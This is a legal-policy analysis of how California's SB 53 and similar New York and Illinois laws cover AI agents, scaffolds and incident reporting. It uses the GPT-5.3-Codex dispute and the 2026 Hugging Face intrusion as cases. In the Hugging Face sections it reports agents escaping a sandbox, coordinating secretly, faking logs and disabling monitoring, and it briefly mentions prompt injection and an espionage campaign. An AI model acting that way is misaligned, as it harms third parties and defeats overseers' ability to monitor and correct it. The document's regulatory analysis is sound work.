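OpenAI has published system cards that cover agents as well as models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes a new model together with Codex, the coding agent that runs it. The earlier card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* also covered training measures and product controls, such as the sandbox, an isolated space where the agent runs. Because GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model, its release called for a transparency report whether or not OpenAI sold it as an agent.

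The 2026 card also records an addition much closer to Case A. OpenAI first launched the cloud version of Codex without network access, then later let users choose which websites the agent could reach for each project. OpenAI warns that this access can expose the agent to hostile instructions hidden in web pages and cause passwords to leak. Giving an agent internet access doesn't require changing the model's weights. If a company did this today, SB 53 would probably require a new report only if the company's framework counted such a change.

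According to the card, the security firm Irregular tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex before release, giving it web search, up to 1,000 turns per challenge and compaction of long histories. Irregular also switched off the approvals and the sandbox, and restarted the agent when it gave up. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks. These conditions cover much of what the Case A agent adds, so a developer that had tested under them could reasonably argue that its published results still applied.

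Comparisons between models are less reliable when the scaffold also changes. GPT-5.2-thinking, an older model, scored 100% on the same network attacks, but Irregular tested it in Irregular's own harness and GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's. Readers of the card cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the release of GPT-5.3-Codex raised the question of what complying with a framework means. OpenAI's framework has levels of danger called High and Critical, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch. It passed 12 of 15 scenarios in an emulated network, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and met OpenAI's thresholds on two other hacking tests. OpenAI called the classification a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached High.

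The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that a High cybersecurity rating required safeguards against a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The group said that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, and that SB 53 had made the commitment legally binding.

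OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that a High rating alone was enough to require the safeguards. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

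The dispute is partly about what the framework meant on the day of the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI presented its note in the card as explaining what it had always intended. If a court instead saw the note as a material change to the framework, SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions, but the version Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues consulted on 18 August still dated from April 2025.

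OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagree about whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on expert judgement and substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not prove that the new one lacked long-range autonomy.

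The system card contains evidence for both positions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens, and OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

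If the safeguards were necessary, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had them. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and it concedes in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment safeguards. The monitoring might also have missed an experimental agent, because it covered use through "standard scaffolds".

Under OpenAI's reading, launching an agent could trigger duties without any new training. Long-range autonomy depends partly on the scaffold, and OpenAI used compaction in its tests to measure performance over longer periods. Suppose the Case A model has High cyber capability but loses track of its work after an hour, and the developer later gives it better memory and permission to run all night. The agent might then meet both of OpenAI's conditions with the same weights, and the developer might not know unless it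 tested the agent again. If both conditions were met, a developer with that framework would need the misalignment safeguards even if it owed no new transparency report.

In July, two later OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that the models were said to have worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. An attack by later models is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI could not easily give the same answer again.

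Nolan's July article calls OpenAI's framework a voluntary commitment, while the February article calls its promises legally binding in California. The February description is more accurate for a company that SB 53 covers. The law requires OpenAI to comply with its framework, even though OpenAI chose what to promise in it.

### What the attorney general has done

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex. Its later public actions have concerned the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office announced that it had demanded more information from OpenAI in a formal investigation.

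Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

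The press accounts mention neither an SB 53 claim nor GPT-5.3-Codex, so the February allegation appears to remain untested in court. California may have sued under other laws because the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Those laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 allows only a capped penalty, while Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer that satisfies its framework can still face a suit over how it tests or sells an agent.

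### Launching the same agent in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois follow California's template, so the same uncertainty about a "substantially modified" model arises there. The main differences for Case A are the starting dates and Illinois's yearly independent audit.

| Agent launched in | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | SB 53 in force | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
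| June 2027 | SB 53 in force | In force | In force, except the framework and audit duties |
| June 2028 | SB 53 in force | In force | In force, including the framework and audit duties |

The start dates could leave a gap. If the developer released its model in 2026 and launches the agent in June 2027, the model came out too early to need a New York or Illinois report. The agent would need one only if it counted as a substantial modification. During 2027, Illinois also will not require a company to explain in a framework how it decides this, although a large developer will already have explained it in its California framework.

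From 2028, Illinois's audit could address ARI's complaint about verification, because an independent auditor with access to a company's records could find out whether it tested the Case A agent when its framework required a test. But the audit is yearly, so an agent launched in February might run for most of a year before anyone outside the company checked. And if the auditor's task is to compare the company's conduct with its own framework, and that framework requires new tests only after further training, the auditor would have no missed test to report.

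## Do the definitions of harm and of a reportable incident cover autonomous action?

A developer that does not have to publish a new transparency report on an agent may still have to report incidents involving the agent to the state. In California, this depends on SB 53's definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident."

SB 53 uses the word "autonomy" only in its definition of an AI model, which a system can meet at any level of autonomy. A model's level of autonomy therefore doesn't affect whether the law covers it, and matters only in the definitions of harm.

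### Unsupervised conduct and the size of the harm

As the California Legislature defines it, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it must come from a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

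- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The settings of a scaffold can decide whether the second item applies. Suppose a criminal uses the Case A agent to attack a bank and causes $2 billion in damage. The second item doesn't cover the attack if the criminal reads and approves every command, because a human is supervising it, but it does cover the same attack if the criminal turns off approvals and leaves the agent unattended. SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, so it's unclear whether the item covers an attack by someone who approves hundreds of commands an hour without reading them.

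The thresholds exclude most of the harm that agents are likely to cause. If agents sold to 40 customers each cause $30 million of damage in unrelated incidents, the total is $1.2 billion, but each incident is far below the threshold. Damage to intangible property, such as data, counts toward the threshold, but a fall in a company's share value doesn't.

The definition also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm", so it does not exempt every agent. When an agent breaks into a server, the model's output normally determines each step, so the model contributes materially even though the scaffold carries out the commands. The exclusion would apply if an ordinary scanning program did the damage and the model only wrote a summary afterwards.

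### Four kinds of reportable incident

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
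2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The third kind has a low threshold for injury and excludes property damage. An agent that escapes control and breaks one person's wrist with a warehouse robot has caused a reportable incident. If it instead destroys $900 million worth of records, the incident is reportable only if the agent also deceived its developer in the way the fourth kind describes. The fourth is the only kind that doesn't require actual harm.

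SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which includes property damage after unauthorised access to the weights. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen the developer's duty to report.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

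### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. To get an accurate measurement, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Agents running on these models left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

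*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, Mission Local, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer data sets and that the attack affected no other customer-facing models, data sets, applications or packages. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, which is consistent with Hugging Face's account only if OpenAI meant its own customers. In these accounts, neither company reported any deaths or injuries or estimated the financial damage.

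Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to the Associated Press.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

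### Did the attack meet the definition?

Assuming OpenAI trained the models with more than 10^26 operations, the state is clearly right about the first three kinds of incident. The first requires both unauthorised access to weights and an injury. OpenAI had certainly lost control of its agents, but the third kind also requires an injury.

The second kind falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk only because of its scale. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which matches two of the three items in the definition. But if the loss consisted of the five data sets, they would have to average more than $200 million each in value for the loss to exceed $1 billion.

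The fourth kind is harder to rule out. The statute excludes some evaluations from it, but the exclusion is narrower than press coverage suggested. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. The exclusion applies only to the fourth kind, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack if a loss of control during the test had injured someone. It also covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

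A different test, reported by KQED, is the kind the exclusion is meant for. In April, a researcher asked an early Mythos model, made by Anthropic, to escape from an isolated system and send word back. If Mythos had deceived Anthropic's monitoring to do this, the exclusion would probably have applied. The model also went further than the researcher had asked, and the case for excluding conduct beyond the challenge would be weaker.

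The exclusion probably didn't apply, although OpenAI could argue that any hacking test with the safety filters off invites a model to get around whatever security it meets. Under the statute, the exclusion depends on what the evaluation was designed to elicit, and there is no sign that OpenAI wanted its agents to deceive the company.

There is also some evidence of deception. Mission Local reports METR's finding that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log that the developer relies on looks like a deceptive technique. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test and faked their logs to get a better score, not to defeat its monitoring.

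The greatest difficulty is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI's own statement, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, supports the case for reporting. It called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The attorney general's complaint goes further, warning that any product or service relying on a computer system "could be at risk in a future loss-of-control event" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The case against reporting is that the agents were seeking the answers to a test and reached five data sets, which falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

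The state's position on the fourth kind is defensible, but the text doesn't require it. Snow may not have known about the faked logs, because he spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its report of 26 August, and METR's account of them also came out in late August. The office's later statement to Mission Local, as quoted, doesn't address deception. A developer's 15 days start when it discovers the critical safety incident, so evidence of deception that emerged during the investigation could have started them even if the break-in alone did not.

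A later disclosure raises the same question. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work rather than being tested, the exclusion for evaluations could not apply to anything they did. The state would still have to show that the agents used deception and that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

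### The duty to summarise internal risks

The Office of Emergency Services might also have learned of the attack from the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers must send it, normally every three months. SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", but testing an unreleased model on the company's own machines fits the term's ordinary meaning.

The duty therefore probably applied to OpenAI's testing, but the state might have learned nothing about the attack from it, because it requires summaries of risk assessments, not of incidents. OpenAI could have reported that it considered a catastrophe from internal testing unlikely without mentioning Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reassessed the risk in August, a three-month schedule would have allowed it to send the summary as late as November.

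The summaries are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI sent one. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The attorney general's investigation appears to have produced more information than SB 53's reporting rules. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents under test had escaped its control more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. The complaint also accuses the company of withholding details of other incidents it knew about. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court, but a confirmed total near 80 would mean that the reporting threshold excluded a great deal of evidence about how often agents escape control.

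### Network access and coordination

The harm to Hugging Face depended on the agents' network access as well as their skill, because an agent can't break into servers it can't reach. OpenAI had chosen to measure the agents' hacking skill, which existed before they had a real target, just as the hypothetical model could write exploits without an internet connection.

How much coordination contributed is less certain. A message board can serve as shared memory, so one agent's discovery saves hundreds of others from repeating its work. About 58% of the agents that found the board joined the attack. But nobody appears to have run the same models without the board, and a single agent with enough time might have reached the same data sets.

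OpenAI listed the ability to "collaborate through unapproved channels" among the things highly capable agents can now do. Coordination is therefore partly a property of the models, which makes it harder to distinguish a model from its scaffold. OpenAI had not approved the board for communication, so nobody could have predicted how the agents worked together from a list of the tools it had given them.

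Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, told Mission Local that reinforcement learning was "the exact issue that caused" the incident. If he is right, part of the cause lies in the weights. Training may have made the agents more inclined to seek the answers by any available route, but the network and the board still determined which routes existed.

None of SB 53's four kinds of incident refers to network access, tools or the number of agents. A developer can connect a thousand more agents to one another without having to report it, unless the agents hurt someone, cause a catastrophe or deceive the developer. If the models involved in the Hugging Face attack were above the compute threshold, the law covered their developer, but the attack probably wasn't a reportable incident.

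### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act came much closer to treating autonomous behaviour as an incident in itself. It covered events in which a frontier model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested, as well as critical failures of technical or administrative controls. Either kind of event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer then had 72 hours to report it.

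The attack on Hugging Face fits both of those descriptions, and the first version neither excluded evaluations nor required deception. The dispute would have been over whether the attack showed an increased risk of critical harm. California's fourth kind of incident raises a similar question, but only after someone has established that the model deceived its developer.

That version never took effect. The 2026 amendment replaced its definitions with ones modelled on California's but kept the 72-hour deadline. From January 2027, a similar attack would therefore raise much the same questions in New York as in California, but the developer would have less time to answer them.

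Illinois follows the same template. If its incident clauses match California's as closely as its other definitions do, a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion will be reportable there only if the model also deceived its developer. New York's deadline and Illinois's audits support The Next Web's description of the two laws as carrying stronger requirements than California's, but neither provision makes more kinds of autonomous action reportable.

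### OpenAI's proposal and Wiener's response

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, The Next Web reports. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would meet this description, which does not require deaths, deception or a billion-dollar loss.

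The proposal would still leave out many incidents. KQED describes a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI's wording would not cover that escape unless it also compromised somebody's confidential information. Nor would it cover an agent that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring, because OpenAI isn't a third party. As The Next Web describes it, the proposal creates a duty to monitor, but the state would learn nothing without a matching duty to report.

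OpenAI's focus on models in training also explains only part of the gap. SB 53 already covers incidents involving unreleased models, and reports must include whether an incident was associated with internal use. A model partway through training may not yet have passed 10^26 operations, so covering it would expand the law's scope. For a fully trained model under test, the threshold of harm limits what must be reported.

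State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong but that his work on it wasn't finished. By September, he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. His claim is plausible because SB 1047's incident clause closely resembled New York's first version. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener did not propose new wording for SB 53's definition of an incident in either interview.

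### What California has enacted since

California's new laws since the attack deal mainly with auditing. On 9 September, Newsom signed two bills that create a framework for independent audits of AI systems and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. He had signed 22 major privacy and AI bills by the end of that month, and the subjects listed in National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* don't include incident reporting.

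The 15-day deadline was evidently still in place on 18 November, when Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. The panel proposed shortening the deadline to 48 hours and expanding incident reporting to government agencies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommended protecting contractors and former employees who report safety problems. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

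The shorter deadline would have made no difference to the Hugging Face attack if the attack wasn't reportable. Expanding what companies must report would matter more, but the published summaries don't list which incidents the panel wanted to add. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* similarly urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

Any such change now has to wait for the new Legislature. KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) reports that all pending bills lapsed on 30 November and that lawmakers will meet briefly on 7 December, then recess until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, the legislative expert KALW interviewed, thought a special session before then was unlikely.

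*With Becerra in the wings* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in early December, Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for new AI safety laws before the Legislature passes them. Such an order can speed up implementation, but it can't change a statutory definition. SB 53's incident section lets the Office of Emergency Services make regulations only to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules.

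A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer and recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It doesn't require the department to review the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident.

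## Who answers for an agent built by an outside firm?

In Case B, an outside firm pays for access to a covered frontier model and uses it to build an agent stronger than the developer's own. Suppose the firm sells this agent to companies that want to find security flaws in their networks. The firm decides which tools the agent has and how long it may run without approval.

SB 53's duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the act defines as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The outside firm has done neither, so it doesn't have to publish a framework or a transparency report, or report incidents. The act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to it either. The act's whistleblower protections restrict only how frontier developers treat their staff, so they don't cover the firm's engineers, although California's general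 whistleblower law does.

The firm's size makes no difference. *More on SB 53*, an essay written while the bill was before the Legislature, pointed out that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could stay outside the law by licensing and customising someone else's model. Fine-tuning the model might bring the company within the law, depending on whose training compute counts, but writing a scaffold would not.

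The result will be the same in New York and Illinois from January 2027, because both laws also define a frontier developer by model training. California officials have little room to bring in scaffold builders by changing definitions, although Curl (2025) argued in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the impact of the state's AI laws depends on how officials define terms such as "frontier model". The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations on the definition of a frontier developer must aim at "developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier", and only the Legislature can adopt them.

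### Must the developer test other firms' scaffolds?

Any duty under these laws to assess the outside firm's agent therefore falls on the original developer. There is a good textual argument that California's law creates such a duty. Under that law, catastrophic risk includes foreseeable and material risk from a developer's "deployment" of a model, and deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software". A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk. A developer that sells API access knows that customers will connect the model to terminals, browsers and databases, so it would struggle to argue that agents in general are unforeseeable.

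The exclusion for harm caused in combination with other software supports this reading. If such harm were always outside the definition, the Legislature would have had no reason to limit the exclusion to cases where the model did not materially contribute.

The opposing argument is that a developer can foresee agents in general without foreseeing this one. Goemans and colleagues write that developers try to anticipate such additions in their testing but cannot predict every use of their models, and that the task gets harder as better models make more complex scaffolds worthwhile. The framework duty also requires a developer only to describe an approach and follow it. A company could say that it tests each model in its own best scaffold and leaves a margin for improvements, and it would then have to do only that.

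The opposing argument seems right about the particular scaffold, and the first argument seems right about common ones. A framework that assessed a model only in a chat window would be hard to reconcile with the definition of deployment. But SB 53 does not require the developer to test the outside firm's product unless the developer's own framework promises such tests. If the firm's scaffold becomes well known six months after the model's release, the risk is then plainly foreseeable. The act requires a yearly review of the framework, but it sets no date for assessing the model again.

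To learn more before release, a developer can invite outside builders to try their scaffolds on the model. These trials would not require a transparency report, because SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. The trials would cover only builders that the developer knows about and that agree to take part.

Once the agent is on sale, the developer also has to be careful what it says about the model. Suppose its transparency report honestly stated that the model could not complete a simulated network attack, and the outside firm then shows its agent completing one. If the developer knows this and repeats the old claim without qualification, it risks making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

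Under SB 53, the developer must also report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", whoever built the scaffold. But the developer can report only what it discovers, and SB 53 doesn't require the outside firm to tell the developer if the firm's agent escapes control and injures someone.

Deception is even harder to fit into Case B, because the statute covers only deception "against the frontier developer". The people watching the agent most closely probably work for the outside firm. If the agent falsifies its logs to mislead them, and the developer's own controls and monitoring are unaffected, the deception isn't reportable.

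### Can an outsider's change make a new report due?

A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. *More on SB 53* asked "modified by whom?" and warned that the original developer might have to update its report after a stranger altered the model, even if the stranger was anonymous or refused to cooperate. The essay proposed adding a sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new disclosure duties for the original developer.

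California enacted the law without that sentence, and Illinois legislators considered a similar one and dropped it. But the worry is smaller than the essay suggests, because the duty applies when a frontier developer is "deploying" the modified version. In Case B, the developer keeps supplying the same model to the firm. Even if a scaffold counted as a modification, which is doubtful, the outside firm would be deploying the modified version. The developer therefore owes no new report.

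The answer could change if the developer takes part in the modification. Some developers offer a fine-tuning service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the developer trains and hosts the modified model. The developer is making a modified version available to a third party, so it may owe a report if the change is substantial. If the developer instead buys the outside firm's agent and sells it under its own name, the question is the same as in Case A.

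Responsibility is less certain when a subsidiary builds the agent. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that a developer could set up a separate company to make modifications that the law restricts the main business from making. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold but has no similar rule for their products. A subsidiary that only wrote scaffolds could claim to be an outside builder, though a court might treat its launch as the developer's own.

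### A hostile builder and 30 commercial agents

How much these gaps matter depends partly on what outside builders do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and published its findings on 13 November. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* reports that suspected Chinese state-backed hackers had misused Claude Code to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Most of the attacks failed, but Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without significant human intervention.

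A state-backed espionage group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code and used it in an attack campaign. This shows that a hostile user can turn a product sold for ordinary programming into part of an attack system without access to the model's weights. It doesn't show how much the scaffold added, because nobody can run the same attack with an unmodified Claude Code for comparison. The campaign is also weak evidence for placing duties on commercial builders, since such a group would not have registered with a regulator.

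Evidence on commercial builders is mostly about disclosure. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It covered eight safety subjects for each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. The companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23.

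Nearly all the agents depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models, as do the three agents with documented third-party testing. This suggests that outside firms publish the least about their agents, although they are best placed to describe them.

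HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up agents for their own work, runs only on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues report that Breeze had undergone penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, but HubSpot provided neither the method nor the results. HubSpot's business customers also shape what the agent does, because they configure it and decide whether certain actions need approval, but they cannot inspect the model. HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use the agent.

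Companies may have run safety tests that they did not disclose. Staufer and colleagues used only public information, and just four companies sent substantive comments on the entries about their products. Companies that train their own models can also disclose little. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, tied with Manus for the least safety information, each covering one subject out of eight. The Index also leaves out specialised agents, such as a product made only for hacking tests, so it would not have included the agent in Case B.

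### Should a statute cover downstream developers?

Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's foundation model, and they expressly include scaffold builders. They see advantages in regulating such firms directly. If a firm made a dangerous modification, a regulator could act against it without waiting for the original developer. Responsible firms would know what the law required of them. With even a light duty to register, the government would know who was building what.

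The main difficulty with regulating outside firms is how many there are. More than 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI models in early 2023, and more than 18,000 did by the end of that year. Compliance costs would be hardest on small firms and could push some out of the market, which would strengthen the large developers. A regulator supervising thousands of firms might also examine each one poorly. And an outside firm may not know enough about the model to find or fix a risk, especially if it can access the model only through an interface.

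Most of those firms would also pose little frontier risk, because few of their systems advance what AI can do. Goemans and colleagues argue that the provider should take at least some responsibility when its system is significantly more capable than the base model, and they give a third-party coding assistant as a possible example. They admit that such providers are hard to find among so many.

Benchmark scores would give a regulator limited help, because a scaffold's effect varies between runs and between models, and a firm can keep its best scaffold private. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, but this would catch only published scaffolds.

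Williams and colleagues propose a narrower rule to avoid regulating everybody. It would cover only firms that modify an already regulated model, and only if they knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards or had other reasons to believe their changes could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, a large rise in capability on tasks used in high-risk fields, or the use of a large amount of computing power for the modification. These firms would have to register, then show either that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had put effective protections in place.

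The firm in Case B has not changed the safeguards and used almost no computing to write its scaffold. Williams and colleagues suggest that the computing test might start at 10% of the threshold for covered models, which would be 10^25 operations under the American laws. The firm is far below that, but the rule could still cover it because its agent is so good at finding security flaws.

Which agents are covered would then depend largely on what they are compared with. Almost any working agent is far more capable at hacking than the same model in a chat window, so that comparison would bring in a large share of the industry. Few agents would be far ahead of the same model in another good scaffold, and a rule based on that comparison would pick out the unusual products that worry Goemans and colleagues. The second comparison is better for this purpose, though someone would have to keep the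 reference scaffold up to date.

The rule also depends on what the firm has reason to believe, and a firm that never tests its agent will have fewer such reasons. Regulators would need to require a basic test or treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The rule would not cover Case C in the American states, because the original model in that case is below their thresholds. Williams and colleagues accept that a strong enough addition could make a less advanced model dangerous, but they exclude such models to keep the rule narrow.

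They don't recommend adopting it yet. They would start with voluntary guidance and require original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. If modified models still caused enough harm, they would then impose duties on downstream firms. In March 2025, they found verified examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce". The espionage campaign became public later that year, but it is a better argument for monitoring access to models than for regulating the firms that build on them openly.

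### Contracts and monitoring

The original developer already has some control over the outside firm, because it can cut off access to the model. It can also check who a customer is before granting access, forbid certain uses in its terms and watch the traffic through its interface. Many developers say they monitor customers' activity and prohibit attempts to get around safety features.

In Case B, the developer can see the agent's instructions, results and commands, because they all pass through its interface. But it cannot see whether a person approved the command or whether the owner of the target network agreed to the test. An authorised search for security flaws and a real break-in can look much alike in the text. If a builder divides the work among models from several companies, each company sees only part of it.

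Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service. It did so only after the attacks had begun, so monitoring helped limit the harm but did not prevent it.

A contract could also fill the reporting gap. The developer could require the firm to tell it within two days about any loss of control or injury involving the agent, which would give the developer the facts it needs for its own report to the state. SB 53 doesn't require such a clause, and a developer may hesitate to add one because its 15-day reporting deadline starts only when it learns of an incident.

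Stronger control has drawbacks for customers. Close monitoring means storing and reading their confidential work. A developer that fears liability might forbid useful modifications along with dangerous ones. In Case B, the developer also competes with the firm whose access it controls, so it could use a safety rule as a pretext to remove a better product from the market.

None of this works once a developer has released a model's weights. The licence can prohibit dangerous uses, but the developer may not know who has downloaded the model, receives none of their requests and cannot take back the copies. Before releasing the weights, the developer can test likely modifications and publish what it learns, and it can decide not to release them.

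### Negligence and product liability

SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so the outside firm must still take reasonable care to avoid harming others, as negligence law requires. If the firm's agent disables a hospital's network during a security test because the firm set no limits on which machines the agent could access, the hospital could sue the firm. The hospital might also sue the developer, but it would have to show that the developer's own carelessness contributed to the damage.

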